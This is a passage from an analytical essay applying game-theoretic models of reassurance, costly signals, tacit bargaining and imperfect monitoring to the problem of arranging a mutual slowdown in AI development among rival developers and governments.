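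Each type does best by behaving as assumed, so this is a separating equilibrium. Both players are trustworthy in 49 per cent of pairings, and these pairs now end in mutual restraint, whereas they raced in the single-round game. But a trustworthy player who meets an aggressive one loses 6.4 points in the opening round.

The weight *α* has to be at least 3*t*/(9 − 8*t*) so that aggressive players race in the opening round, and at most 3*t*/(9 − 10*t*) so that trustworthy players restrain, where *t* is the level of trust.

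| Trust | Smallest opening round that an aggressive type won't copy | Largest that a trustworthy type will risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.62 | 1.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| 0.3 | 0.136 | 0.150 |
| 0.1 | 0.0366 | 0.0375 |

If the opening round is too important to fall within this range, Yoder and Haynes find that nobody risks restraint and both types race throughout. If it is too trivial, aggressive players sometimes copy the gesture. Restraint is then only partial evidence of trustworthiness, and trustworthy players respond to it with restraint only some of the time. When initial trust is high and the opening round is small, both types restrain in that round, and aggressive players exploit their rivals later, when more is at stake. Racing in both rounds is also always an equilibrium, but Kydd, like Yoder and Haynes, sets it aside as unrealistic for players who trust each other enough to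 do better.

Kydd's dispute with offensive realists, who hold that states have to assume the worst about each other, centres on the need to choose a gesture of the right size. The realists call this a Goldilocks problem. When states are insecure, even benign ones will not risk a gesture, and when they are safe, hostile ones will make one too. Kydd answers that a suitable opening round exists for benign states "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with".

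The table partly supports each side. The range never disappears, but at a trust of 0.1 its upper end is only 2.5 per cent above its lower end. No government or company can measure the stakes that precisely, and the two rivals would have to agree on the measurement. Yoder and Haynes also found in the laboratory that reassurance was harder when trust began low.

### How much an aggressive player gains from being believed

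Kydd's guarantee also depends on how much a player gains in the main round by winning its rival's trust. In the example, both types gain 3 points. A trustworthy player gets 4 from mutual restraint instead of 1 from a race, and an aggressive player gets 4 from exploiting its rival instead of 1. Their incentives to earn trust differ only in the opening round, where restraint means giving up a chance to exploit the rival, which only an aggressive player wants.

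Suppose instead that an aggressive player gets 9 from exploiting a restrained rival and 4 from mutual restraint. Winning trust is now worth 8 to it in the main round, so it will put up with much more in the opening round. At a trust of 0.7, the usable range shrinks to between 0.90 and 1.05. Below a trust of about 0.66, no opening round works. The aggressive player is now more willing to take risks than the other type, a case Kydd's condition excludes.

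The same thing happens with a simpler gesture. Suppose one player can visibly throw away something of value, and its rival will restrain if it makes this gesture and race if it doesn't. A trustworthy player will give up as much as 3 to win trust, the difference between its payoffs of 4 with trust and 1 without it. If an aggressive player gets 3 from exploiting its rival and less from mutual restraint, winning trust is worth only 2 to it, so only the trustworthy player would make a gesture that sacrifices between 2 and 3. But if the aggressive player gets 9 from exploitation, it will give up as much as 8, and any sacrifice large enough to deter it would be more than the trustworthy player would accept.

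A bond can still work in that case. Suppose the player deposits something valuable with a third party and forfeits it only if the player races against a restrained rival. A trustworthy player never intends to do that, so it loses nothing by posting the bond, however large. Once an aggressive player has posted the bond, it gets 9 minus the bond if it races against a restrained rival and 4 if both show restraint, so a bond of at least 5 is enough to keep it restrained.

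An aggressive player would make the deposit too, because 4 is better than the 1 it would get from a race, so the bond does not show the rival which type the player is. But the rival has less need to know, because either type will hold back after making the deposit.

This reasoning assumes that the third party always discovers a breach. If it discovers only one breach in five, the bond has to be 25 instead of 5 to have the same effect. A trustworthy player gains 3 from winning its rival's trust, so it will not risk a bond of 25 if it thinks the chance of losing it to a false alarm is more than 12 per cent. The third party must also be able to tell who raced first. Otherwise a trustworthy player whose rival cheats must either lose its bond by racing too or stay behind.

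### Four kinds of costly signal

Political scientists classify costly signals by when the sender bears the cost and whether that cost depends on the sender's later actions. James Fearon distinguished two kinds in 1997, sunk costs and tied hands, and Kai Quek added two more in 2021.

| Kind | When the sender pays | Effect of its later conduct | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | Now | None | The expense of mobilising troops |
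| Tied hands | Later | It pays only if it breaks its commitment | Loss of reputation after a public promise |
| Instalment cost | Later | None | Upkeep of a foreign military base |
| Reducible cost | Now | It recovers some or all of the cost if it acts as it signalled it would | A deposit that a third party returns |

The thrown-away gesture in the last example is a sunk cost, and the bond is a reducible one. Many real signals combine different types of cost. Mobilising troops, for example, costs money immediately, but it also makes a state more likely to win a war, which changes whether it wants to fight one. Restraint in Kydd's opening round is hard to put in any single row because its cost depends on what the rival does at the same time.

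Most of this work deals with threats, where a state wants to look willing to fight. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, argues that reassurance is systematically harder. A state that is willing to fight can often find signals that would harm only a bluffing state. The best-known peaceful gestures, such as cutting arms, make even an honest sender less secure, so honest senders are reluctant to use them. That reluctance makes it easier for dishonest senders to pass as honest.

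### When the prize is a decisive advantage

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, apply all four kinds of signal to AI. They suppose that the United States may obtain much more powerful AI than other countries, and that those countries may fear this would give it a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the ability to get its way in every area of power and to keep that position indefinitely. Patell and Guest doubt that such an advantage is possible, but a government that feared for its country's survival might attack first anyway. They ask how the United States could persuade such a government not to attack.

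Their "restraint" differs from the kind discussed so far. It means that a country with powerful AI doesn't use it to threaten another country's survival. The country need not slow down at all, and in their formal models it always gets the advantage unless its adversary starts a war. The paper is therefore about avoiding a preventive war, and its results apply only indirectly to a mutual slowdown.

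In each of their games, State A is either restrained or aggressive, and only A knows which. A sends a signal of cost *m*. State B sees the signal and decides whether to attack. If B does not attack, A obtains a decisive advantage and chooses whether to exploit it. War gives each side a payoff of −*c*. Exploitation gives A a payoff of *V*<sub>D</sub> if it is aggressive and 0 if it is restrained, and gives B −*V*<sub>B</sub>, which is worse for B than war. If A doesn't exploit its advantage, both get 0, minus the cost of any signals A sent.

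Suppose that war costs each side 5 and that exploitation is worth 20 to an aggressive A. If B will attack unless A sends a signal, a restrained A will sink up to 5 to avoid the war. An aggressive A will sink up to 25, because peace saves it the 5 and lets it collect the 20. An aggressive state would accept any sunk cost that a restrained one would, and more readily. Instalment costs fail as signals of restraint for the same reason, since A owes them whether or not it exploits its advantage.

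Patell and Guest attribute this failure to the size of the prize. But in their formal model, sunk costs fail even if the prize is tiny, because both types of A value peace without exploitation equally and only the aggressive type gains anything extra from exploitation. In the earlier gesture example, a sunk cost worked when exploitation was worth only 3, because a trustworthy player valued mutual restraint highly enough. So the size of the prize does matter in a more general model, where a sunk cost works if honest players gain more from being believed than dishonest ones do, which is very unlikely when the prize is a decisive advantage.

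Tied hands work better, because if A would lose at least 20 by breaking the commitment, even an aggressive A will leave its advantage unused. B can then stay calm without knowing which type it faces. Reducible costs give the same result, except that A bears the penalty in advance and recovers it through good behaviour. As with the bond, the signal doesn't reveal A's type, because even an aggressive A would rather send it and then behave than fight a war.

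Patell and Guest find one exception, in which accurate information leads to war. An aggressive A may be so afraid of leaving its advantage unused, perhaps because B could then catch up, that it would rather fight immediately. If the penalty in this example is also at least 25, this A will refuse to send the signal. Its refusal reveals its type, and B attacks.

It is hard to see what could impose a penalty of 20. Promises usually bind governments because voters or other states punish those that break them. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, particularly if the United States gained from it. Other states normally enforce promises through their future dealings with a country, but they may have little leverage over one with a decisive advantage. Patell and Guest expect that breaking a promise would still damage a country's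 reputation somewhat, but probably not enough to make the promise credible by itself.

They call the difficulty of signalling across such a change the power-shift problem. A sum of money that looks huge today may be trivial to a country that powerful AI has made much richer, and how a country behaves under today's constraints may reveal little about how it would behave without them. Yoder finds a similar problem in international politics generally. As a rising power grows stronger, its threats become more believable, because it will be more willing to fight later, but its reassurances become less believable.

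### Leaders change, and adversaries are unsure

Patell and Guest also describe a type-shift problem. Standard models assume that a player's type stays fixed, but governments change, and leaders may want different things once they have more power. Let *p* be the probability that a restrained A will have become aggressive by the time it gains its advantage. B attacks when *p* is greater than *c*/*V*<sub>B</sub>. If B would lose 5 from war (*c*) and 50 from being exploited (*V*<sub>B</sub>), it attacks when *p* is above 10 per cent.

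They present this as a way for the tied-hands solution to break down, but that doesn't quite follow from their model. A penalty large enough to stop an aggressive A will still work if a restrained A becomes aggressive. A change of type can undermine signals that work by revealing what the sender wants, but it undermines a penalty only if the new leaders value exploitation more than the penalty allowed for, or can escape it.

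The same ratio explains why an uncertain adversary needs less reassurance. Suppose B sees a 50 per cent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would then get one, and a 60 per cent chance that it would use it against B. B's overall estimate of the danger is then 18 per cent, above the 10 per cent that it will tolerate. To prevent an attack, American signals need only reduce the last figure from 60 to 33 per cent. If B were certain that the United States would get a decisive advantage, the signals would have to reduce it to 10 per cent. If B also expects to catch up eventually, the reassurance has to last only until it does.

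In the near term, Patell and Guest propose a package of measures that would each be weak alone:

- Sustained diplomacy. Much of it is cheap talk, but frequent contact gives B fresh evidence about whether A's aims are changing, and A can learn whether B believes it.
- Respect for other countries' sovereignty in model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how an AI system should behave. Training does not always make a system comply.
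- Hardware that prevents AI systems from having particular dangerous capabilities. The technology may take several years to develop, and a system that is merely good at research could still help to design weapons.
- Military and political appointees with a record of favouring restraint, and stricter rules on how the government uses AI internally.
- More oversight by Congress of secret weapons programmes, covert action and first strikes.

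Some of these measures could backfire or leave large gaps. New rules for secret AI weapons might lead an adversary to expect such weapons. A 2014 war powers bill covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, but Patell and Guest point out that an automated first strike might involve no service members and be over sooner than that.

They also consider what they call foreclosure guarantees, which would make exploitation difficult or impossible. For example, the United States could build AI systems that refused to help with it. An adversary would need to be confident that the systems it knew about would refuse, that there were no secret ones, and that the known systems would not help build a successor without the same limits.

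Patell and Guest's more speculative proposals include weapons that can fire only after an attack and a switch that cuts power to key military data centres if the United States strikes first. These devices would have to identify the attacker correctly, and both sides would have reasons to fool them. An error could disable a country's defences. Patell and Guest think it is very unlikely that the United States would agree to anything like this today, and they do not claim that it should.

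### From preventing a war to slowing a race

The result about sunk costs carries over to a slowdown because it depends only on who gains more from being believed. If it would be enormously valuable to be the only developer with a much better system, a developer that plans to break the slowdown has the strongest reason to look sincere. It will give up profits, fund research and accept criticism if this persuades its rivals to stop, so rivals can infer less from such sacrifices when the lead is more valuable.

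The benefit of uncertainty carries over less well to AI. In Patell and Guest's model, B holds back partly because the alternative is a terrible war. A developer that doubts its rival's restraint can instead keep racing, which harms it less than a war would. If racing protected B as well as a war would but lowered its payoff by 1 instead of 5, B would tolerate only a 2 per cent risk of exploitation instead of 10 per cent. Doubt about whether a lead would be decisive still helps, because it reduces both the fear of falling behind and the temptation to cheat, so a smaller bond would be enough.

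A slowdown has one clear advantage over the games that Patell and Guest describe, in which A sends one signal and then becomes too strong for anyone to punish. During a slowdown, no developer has such a lead yet, and each must keep choosing restraint month after month. If rivals can see a violation soon enough, they can start racing again before the violator has pulled far ahead. That threat is a penalty for exploitation that doesn't rely on voters, courts or money, but it gets weaker the longer a developer can hide what it is doing.

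Yoder's conditions for reassurance suggest who would take part. The receiver must be unsure of the sender's goals, those goals must not be too far from its own, and it must be able to protect itself in a way that hurts the sender. A developer so far ahead that its rivals cannot hurt it has no reason to reassure them. A common result in models of reassurance is that the greediest players do not pretend, because they would rather take what they want immediately. That leaves the moderately greedy as the players most likely to copy a gesture.

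### Gestures that don't depend on the rival

Kydd's opening round is dangerous because the rival might race in it. A government can avoid that risk by using a policy whose benefits don't depend on what the rival does, usually a domestic one. Suppose trustworthy governments tend to favour some reform for its own sake and aggressive ones tend to dislike it. A trustworthy government will then adopt the reform however little it trusts its rival. An aggressive one would have to accept a policy it dislikes to look trustworthy, and it can't excuse a refusal by saying it feared exploitation. The Goldilocks problem also disappears for the trustworthy government, since a larger reform doesn't expose it to greater danger.

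Such a signal is imperfect because a government's domestic preferences only partly predict its foreign ones. Suppose that 60 per cent of trustworthy governments would adopt the reform and 20 per cent of aggressive ones would. If trust starts at 0.3, seeing the reform raises it to 0.56. That is far below the threshold of 0.9, but it makes the next step much easier. If trust rises this much on both sides, the usable range for an opening round of mutual restraint moves from 0.136–0.150 to 0.38–0.50, which the rivals might be able to hit.

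For AI, the most informative domestic policies may not have this advantage. A legal limit on large training runs would be strong evidence of a government's willingness to slow down, but the sacrifice involved depends heavily on whether other countries have similar limits. Protecting employees who report dangerous practices requires little sacrifice whatever a country's rivals do, but a government trying to win the race might also introduce that protection. Such a law would probably work best as a preliminary step that also makes later violations harder to hide.

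Haynes and Yoder (2020), in *Offsetting Uncertainty*, identify another situation in which honesty is safer than the usual models imply. Those models assume that each side knows what the other would regard as cooperation. On many issues neither side knows this, and Haynes and Yoder show that this mutual uncertainty encourages honest behaviour.

Suppose, for example, that a player prefers policy X to policy Y by 1 point, and gains 3 points if its rival sees that they want the same thing. If the player knows that the rival prefers Y, it will choose Y and pretend to prefer it. If it thinks the rival is equally likely to prefer either, it will choose X, because pretending would lose it 1 point without making it more likely to match the rival's preference. It will pretend only if it is more than two-thirds sure that the rival prefers Y. Uncertainty about the rival's preference therefore makes the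 player's choice better evidence of what it wants.

Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Mutual uncertainty and credible reassurance*, suggest that this could make misplaced suspicion easy to overcome in a range of realistic conditions. The result probably doesn't apply to the central question of a mutual slowdown, because everyone knows that a rival would welcome a cancelled training run. It fits side issues better, such as when a developer may not know whether a foreign government would see the free release of a model as sharing the benefits of AI or as spreading the danger.

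How far ahead the players look also matters, but the overall effect is unclear. A player that cares little about the main round has less reason to take risks in the opening one, but an impatient aggressor also has less reason to hide its intentions and wait. Haynes finds in *A Question of Costliness* that short time horizons can lead to hedging in some conditions, which makes it harder for a benign state to signal its intentions. A company that needs new funding within a year may face the same difficulty.

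### Which AI gestures would an aggressive developer copy?

Spending on safety is a poor test of whether a developer is trustworthy, because an aggressive developer also wants reliable systems. Patell and Guest note that making AI systems follow their specifications is useful to developers and governments anyway, so paying for such work reveals little about their intentions.

Postponing a product is more expensive but not much more informative, because the developer can keep racing in the meantime. If it expects to win, the revenue is worth losing. The same is true of donations and of giving up a profitable market.

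Stopping capability work is a better test, because it takes away what an aggressive developer most wants. The closest thing to Kydd's opening round would be a short mutual pause in large training runs, followed by a longer one if both sides kept to it. An aggressive developer would be tempted to use the first pause to get ahead. But if that pause were so short that cheating gained almost nothing, the developer would wait to cheat until the longer one. Each side would also need to be able to see whether the other had stopped.

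Even a real pause can be hard to interpret. Yoder points out that reassurance works less well when the receiver can't tell which concern motivates the sender's behaviour. A developer might pause because it wants a slowdown, or because it lacks chips, fears a lawsuit or has found a security flaw. It gives up nothing extra by pausing when it would have had to anyway, so rivals should learn most from a pause made when the developer has the means and a strong commercial reason to continue.

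Bonds don't require the other side to judge a state's motives. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep a large number of its AI chips in a country over which it has little control, and use them remotely. If it broke its commitment, the host could seize or destroy them. The United States would never need to take the chips back, which avoids one problem with money in escrow: a state can wait for the refund and then cheat. In a slowdown, developers could make a similar arrangement and forfeit their chips if they exceeded an agreed limit on training.

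An aggressive developer would probably agree to this too, but it would then have a reason to comply. Making the bond large enough is difficult. The deposited chips lose value as better ones appear, while the value of breaking the agreement may increase, so developers would have to keep adding to the bond. They could also train in secret on chips kept at home. And a government with a powerful enough system might take its bond back by force, though Patell and Guest think a host able to destroy the chips quickly would make this harder.

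Offering access to inspectors is a better signal of honesty than most sacrifices, because a developer with a hidden training run risks exposure, while an honest one mainly risks its trade secrets. An inspection that could check how much computing power a developer was using without revealing its methods would reduce the honest developer's risk and leave the cheat's almost unchanged. But Patell and Guest say this kind of verification technology is still at an early stage, and ruling out secret data centres might require intrusive tracking of large amounts of computing power across a whole country.

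## Theory: restraint by example when actions are seen imperfectly

Rivals without inspectors or bonds can still watch each other and respond to what they see. In *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control*, Downs and Rocke (1987) define tacit bargaining as a state's attempt to change another's policy through its own behaviour instead of through diplomacy. One of their examples is a country at war that refrains from using chemical weapons in the hope that its enemy will do the same.

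In 1960 Schelling used the example of poison gas to explain which limits enemies can keep to without discussing them. Each side can arrive at "no gas" on its own. A rule allowing some gas would have to specify how much, where and in what circumstances, and the two sides would probably choose different answers. Tacit bargaining therefore favours rules with an obvious stopping point, even when a compromise would suit both sides better.

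### How large a gesture has to be

The simplest approach, Osgood's, is to cut first and wait for a reply. Downs and Rocke quote a drastic version that the physicist Richard Garwin proposed in 1985. The United States would temporarily halve its nuclear forces by sending half its submarines to the Antarctic, piling 20 metres of earth over half its Minuteman missile silos and putting half its strategic bombers in mothballs. It would then invite the Soviet Union to do the same within six weeks, and make the arrangement permanent if the Soviets did so. The cut was meant to be reversible, and its size would have made it hard to miss.

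A rival might mistake a smaller cut for an error in its own intelligence. Suppose the rival's estimates of an arsenal have a standard error of 10 per cent of the arsenal's size, and it initially puts the probability that the other side is making a cut of a given size at 30 per cent. If it then observes exactly the fall that cut would produce, Bayes's rule raises that probability to 41 per cent for a cut of a tenth, 76 per cent for a fifth and 97 per cent for three tenths.

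A state must make even larger gestures when its rival's observers are biased. If the rival's analysts unknowingly understate every cut by 10 percentage points, a cut of 20 per cent looks like one of 10. Because 10 is as far from zero as it is from 20, the rival's estimate stays at 30 per cent. Downs and Rocke built a bias into their computer simulation of an arms race. They remark that a larger bias would have made tacit bargaining almost impossible, and that a smaller one would have been historically naive.

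A rival that notices the cut may still respond with a smaller one. In the simulation, a cautious state answers a conciliatory move by going halfway between that move and its own last one. Suppose two states take turns, each adding 10 missiles per turn. If one stops adding missiles, the other adds 5. If the first then matches that, both settle at 5 per turn, and the race continues at half speed. To stop the race, the first state would have to scrap 10 missiles, because the midpoint between −10 and the rival's last move of +10 is zero. But if the rival turns out to be aggressive, the first state loses more by scrapping missiles than by only pausing.

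### What the rival wants and what it controls

No gesture of restraint will work if the rival prefers mutual racing to mutual restraint. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, calls a game Deadlock when at least one side has this preference. He advises analysts who see a conflict to consider Deadlock first, as the more common explanation, before asking why the two sides missed a chance to cooperate.

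If both sides would gain from mutual restraint, a unilateral cut can be enough in an assurance game, but in a prisoner's dilemma the side that cuts first must be ready to race again if its rival does. Negotiation can settle what counts as a matching move, but the parties still need some way to enforce the agreement.

Downs, Rocke and Siverson (1985), in *Arms Races and Cooperation*, compare unilateral action, tacit bargaining and negotiation under four sources of uncertainty: strategic misrepresentation, imperfect intelligence, problems of interpretation and problems of control. Each can defeat reciprocity. A rival may fake a cut, or make a real one that the other side doesn't notice. It may scrap weapons it wanted to retire anyway, which leaves the other side unsure whether the cut was a gesture. A government may also order restraint while its navy, or a company under its jurisdiction, carries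 on as before.

Unilateral action that asks for no reply can also have unexpected effects. Downs and colleagues consider a state that builds defences, which make each enemy weapon 10 per cent less effective. The enemy now needs more weapons to achieve the same military effect, but that effect also costs more. Whether it builds more or fewer weapons depends on how strongly its demand responds to the higher price.

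### Why tit-for-tat breaks down

The best-known rule for reciprocating is tit-for-tat, in which a player begins with restraint and then does whatever its rival appeared to do in the previous round. Oye points out that how well reciprocity works depends on whether players can tell cooperation from betrayal and respond in kind.

Suppose each side misreads the other's last move 2 per cent of the time, independently and in either direction. After a round of mutual restraint, the chance that both read it correctly is 0.98², or about 96 per cent. A run of mutual restraint therefore breaks about once in 25 rounds. The moves that follow depend on whether either side misreads again.

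| This round | Next round if nobody misreads | Next round if one side misreads |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | Both restrain | One races |
| One races | The other races instead | Both restrain or both race, with equal chances |
| Both race | Both race | One races |

After one misreading, the players take turns racing, because each copies the other's last move. Only another mistake can end this pattern, and that mistake is as likely to start a full race as to restore restraint. Returning from a full race to restraint takes at least two more mistakes.

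In the long run, the players must return to mutual restraint as often as they leave it. In each round, mutual restraint has a 3.92 per cent chance of turning into alternation through a single misreading, while alternation has only a 1.96 per cent chance of turning back. Alternation must therefore be twice as common as mutual restraint and, by the same reasoning, twice as common as mutual racing. Two misreadings in the same round don't change these proportions. So both sides show restraint in a quarter of rounds, both race in a quarter, and only one races in the other half.

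The error rate cancels out of this calculation. Better intelligence lengthens both the runs of restraint and the bad spells, since only errors end a bad spell. Better intelligence still helps in a relationship of limited length. If the players start with mutual restraint, the chance that both are restraining 25 rounds later is 46 per cent with an error rate of 2 per cent, and 91 per cent with an error rate of 0.2 per cent. That is a large difference for a slowdown with monthly moves that needs to last about two years.

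In the long run, tit-for-tat with errors earns each player an average of 2 points a round in the prisoner's dilemma, compared with 3 for unbroken mutual restraint. In the assurance game with a severe loss, it averages 0, because each player gets −8 in a quarter of the rounds. If both players raced in every round, each would earn 1, so they would do better to always race than to play tit-for-tat, even though both prefer mutual restraint to any other outcome.

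Suspicious observers, who sometimes mistake restraint for racing but never the reverse, do worse still. If they play tit-for-tat, they eventually enter a full race that nothing can end.

### The price of patience

One remedy is to retaliate only after two apparent violations in a row. At the same error rate, a restrained player provokes false retaliation about once in 2,550 rounds instead of once in 50. With two such players, the first false retaliation comes after roughly 1,300 rounds on average, instead of 25.

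But a cheat can now race for two rounds before its rival responds. In the prisoner's dilemma, if the rival responds after one round by racing permanently, cheating leaves the cheat no better off as long as it values the next round at least a third as much as the current one. If the response comes after two rounds, that threshold rises to 58 per cent. A more careful cheat could race in every other round and almost never trigger a response. It would average about 3.5 points a round while its rival averaged 1.5.

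Failures of internal control are easier to recover from than misreadings, at least if the side responsible finds out about them. A government that learns one of its agencies broke the rules can accept a round of retaliation without replying, and both sides can then return to restraint. But if a rival misreads a government's restraint as a violation, that government doesn't know there is anything to put right, and it sees the rival's retaliation as unprovoked.

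### When both sides see the same evidence

Shared evidence removes this difficulty. In a trigger strategy with limited punishment, both players show restraint until an alarm visible to both goes off. They then race for a fixed number of rounds and return to restraint together. The punishment has to end because some alarms are false, and if it were permanent, a false alarm would eventually end the arrangement.

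Suppose that in the same prisoner's dilemma the alarm goes off in 4 per cent of rounds when both players restrain and in 50 per cent when one of them races. A player who cheats gains 1 point immediately but raises the chance of punishment by 46 percentage points. In one round of punishment the cheater loses about 1.9 points (slightly less than 2, because mutual restraint might have broken down anyway). The expected loss is 46 per cent of that, or about 0.9 points, which is less than the gain, so cheating is still worthwhile. Two rounds of punishment raise the loss to 3.7 points and the expected loss to 1.7, which is enough to deter a patient player. Both players then restrain in 25 out of 27 rounds on average, or 93 per cent, even though alarms interrupt them as often as misreadings interrupt players using tit-for-tat.

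Cheating must still raise the chance of an alarm enough for the punishment to deter it. If the chance rose only from 4 to 5 per cent, no punishment of this kind would be long enough.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024), in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, show that the outcome depends heavily on whether a player knows that its rival has misread it. Their players are unsure of each other's type and take turns to move first. A player sometimes mistakes its rival's restraint for racing, but never the reverse. Two trustworthy players always end up at peace when both can see every misreading, because a player that knows it has been misread understands why its rival is racing and keeps showing restraint until the rival sees it correctly.

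If misreadings are private, one mistake can cause permanent conflict. This can happen in the milder assurance game when trust is 0.7 and restraint has a 2 per cent chance of looking like racing. If player B misreads A's opening move, its estimate of the chance that A is aggressive rises from 30 to 96 per cent, so B races on its own turn. A doesn't know about the mistake, so when it sees B race, its estimate of the chance that B is aggressive rises to 92 per cent. A player moving first in this game will risk restraint only if that estimate is below about 75 per cent. A therefore races, which gives B no reason to change its mind, and neither ever tries restraint again.

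A poor memory can help the two sides return to restraint. If each side remembers only the other's last move, it can't tell how long a conflict has lasted or who began it. As time passes, there have been more chances for an accident to start a conflict, so being in one reveals less about the rival. With the numbers above, trying restraint again becomes worthwhile every eighth round, and at least one side races in 8.6 per cent of rounds. Rarer errors lead to longer conflicts, as with tit-for-tat. If misreadings are ten times rarer, the players wait 78 rounds between attempts, and at least one side still races in 7.5 per cent of rounds.

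Acemoglu and Wolitzky assume, for simplicity, that these players care only about the current round. A patient player might risk a round of restraint to find out whether the conflict was a mistake. It would also have more reason to hide what it knows. Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler studied that problem in the 1960s for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, and their work became the theory of repeated games with incomplete information. A player can benefit from private information only by acting on it, but each such action reveals some of that information. In some of the games they analysed, the better-informed player does best to act as if it didn't have the information.

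### Claims that grow in the dark

Violations are often a matter of degree. *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining* (Wolitzky, 2022) models a claimant who takes some share of a disputed prize and a responder who sees only a noisy signal of how much the claimant took. The responder must either accept the claim or start a conflict that leaves both with nothing. The claimant can take so much that the responder would be better off starting a conflict.

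In a single round, the players know each other's preferences perfectly and may still fight. The responder can't accept every claim, because the claimant would then take more than the whole prize. In the most peaceful equilibrium, the claimant takes exactly the whole prize, and the responder accepts only if the signal is below a certain level. If the signal's standard deviation is half the value of the prize, the responder accepts 70 per cent of the time. If it equals the value of the prize, it accepts only 38 per cent of the time. (Wolitzky's text gives 0.5 as the variance in the first case, but his formula yields 70 per cent when 0.5 is the standard deviation.)

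When the players repeat the game and both see the signal, the responder can hold the claimant to a moderate share by fighting whenever the signal crosses a threshold. The responder will sometimes be tempted not to fight, because the claim is probably moderate and it would lose its own share by fighting. To deter this leniency, both players also switch to conflict if the responder accepts a claim after the signal crosses the threshold. Wolitzky compares this to the trip wires that Schelling thought deterrence needed. The strategy works if the players are patient enough and a very bad signal is strong enough evidence of an excessive claim.

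If only the responder sees the signal, its threat to fight doesn't restrain the claimant. The responder would rather accept any claim that leaves it something than fight, and nobody else can tell that it ignored a warning. The claimant anticipates this and raises its claim until the responder has nothing left to protect. Patience can make open conflict rare without making the claimant more moderate. Wolitzky proves this for strategies that depend only on what both players have seen and the responder's latest signal, and leaves open whether more complicated strategies could do better.

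He concludes that a player that wants to deter excessive claims can gain by committing to publish what it learns. Victims of hacking often do the opposite, keeping an attack secret to avoid having to decide how to respond.

### Why a long future can delay a deal

Repeated play deters cheating only if the players care about the future. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argues that caring about the future also gives them a reason to hold out for better terms. Before states can enforce a deal they have to choose one, and there are usually several that both would prefer to none. In his model, two states first hold out for the deals they each prefer. Once one gives in, they play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each can cheat for a while before the other notices.

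Suppose that a state's gain over having no deal is 20 per cent larger under its preferred deal than under the other one, and that leaders discount the future at 10 per cent a year. In the slowest equilibrium, the average delay is one year, and the states reach agreement within a year 63 per cent of the time. If leaders discount the future at only 5 per cent, the average delay doubles to two years, and the chance of agreement within a year falls to 39 per cent. The delay grows because a more patient state puts more value on the later years under better terms and loses less by waiting.

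Fearon acknowledges that allowing only two possible deals is a severe restriction. If the states could split the difference, they might settle at once, although some models with many possible compromises still produce long delays. He also warns against concluding from the record of negotiations that cheating is a minor worry. Governments seldom bargain seriously over a deal they expect the other side to break, so cases where fear of cheating was decisive may never lead to negotiations.

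His model also implies that states reach agreement faster when the benefits of cooperation will last only a short time. Lopsided deals are harder to enforce because the side that gets less has more to gain by cheating.

### Which AI slowdowns rivals could match without a treaty

Reciprocity works only if rivals can see the restraint and the restraint slows the advance of capabilities. Few forms of AI slowdown clearly meet both conditions.

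| Form of restraint | What a rival can probably see without help | Effect on capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Delaying a product | Almost everything | Small if training and internal use continue |
| Halting construction of large data centres | Most of it, within months | Substantial, but only once existing capacity becomes the limit |
| Stopping large training runs | Little, because the same chips can serve customers | Large and fairly quick |
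| Slowing research on better training methods | Almost nothing | Potentially large |

Product delays are easy to match but reveal little. A halt to new data centres is a better candidate for tacit restraint, because the rule "no new sites" is simple and a building site is hard to hide. But the halt would take effect slowly, and developers might respond by putting more effort into research that outsiders can't see.

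A limit on the size of training runs is closer to Schelling's "some gas". Developers would have to agree on a number and on how to count runs split across several sites, and then revise the limit as better methods got more out of the same computing power. A developer could exceed it by a little more each time. If its rivals learned of this only through private sources, Wolitzky's result suggests they would have trouble deterring it. Each would have a reason to overlook the excess to preserve the slowdown, and the violator could count on that. Published measurements of computing use would help, even if they were less precise than what an intelligence agency knew, because everyone would see the same signs of a possible violation.

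An intelligence agency that catches a foreign developer cheating may want to keep quiet to protect its source. If its government then lets its own companies resume racing without explaining why, the other side sees only an unprovoked violation, as in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's conflict trap.

Fearon's argument applies even if nobody negotiates. The leading developer wants everyone to stop now, which would preserve its lead, while those behind it want to stop only after they have caught up. Each can hold out for its preferred terms by continuing to race. A six-month pause should be easier to agree on than a permanent limit because the terms matter for less time, but it also gives rivals less time to punish a violation.

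Tacit bargaining still matters when there are formal talks. In *Tacit Bargaining, Arms Races, and Arms Control*, Downs and Rocke (1990) consider it especially relevant to keeping treaties in force. AI developers with a written agreement to slow down would still have to decide how to respond to a suspicious chip purchase or an unexplained jump in a rival's results.

The repeated games also assume that every round offers the same choices. In a real slowdown, the threat to resume racing weakens the longer a violation stays hidden. When progress is fast, waiting for a second apparent violation is therefore riskier, but retaliating over a false alarm would also do the most damage.

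## Theory: when the secret is how strong the rival is

A government may understand its rival's aims but not know how strong the rival is, and the rival may want to keep that secret. Weak states hide their weakness so that nobody takes advantage of it, and strong states sometimes hide their strength to avoid sanctions or a pre-emptive attack. Inspections meant to curb an arms race take away the protection this secrecy provides, which in some models makes the race worse.

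### Why a weak state might refuse inspectors

Baliga and Sjöström (2008), in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, study a small power that may try to build advanced weapons and a big power that already has them and may attack. One of their examples is Saddam Hussein, who had weapons of mass destruction in the early 1990s but not in the late 1990s, and in both periods appears to have encouraged doubt about whether he had them. When he told his inner circle that the weapons were gone, he rejected a suggestion to remove all doubt, because he thought his enemies would then attack.

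In the model, only A's leader knows how much A would gain from attacking. Doves would not attack even an unarmed B, hawks would attack even an armed B, and opportunists would attack only if B were unarmed. Suppose the gain from attacking an unarmed B is equally likely to be anything from −5 to 5. If B is armed, A's payoff is 4 lower if it attacks, and 1 lower if it does not attack, because the weapons might spread. Then half of A's possible leaders are doves, 30 per cent are opportunists (with gains between 0 and 3) and 20 per cent are hawks.

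If inspectors reveal everything, arming cuts B's chance of being attacked from 50 per cent to 20 per cent, so B tries to build the weapons unless they are very expensive. If a programme has an 80 per cent chance of success, B then ends up armed 80 per cent of the time.

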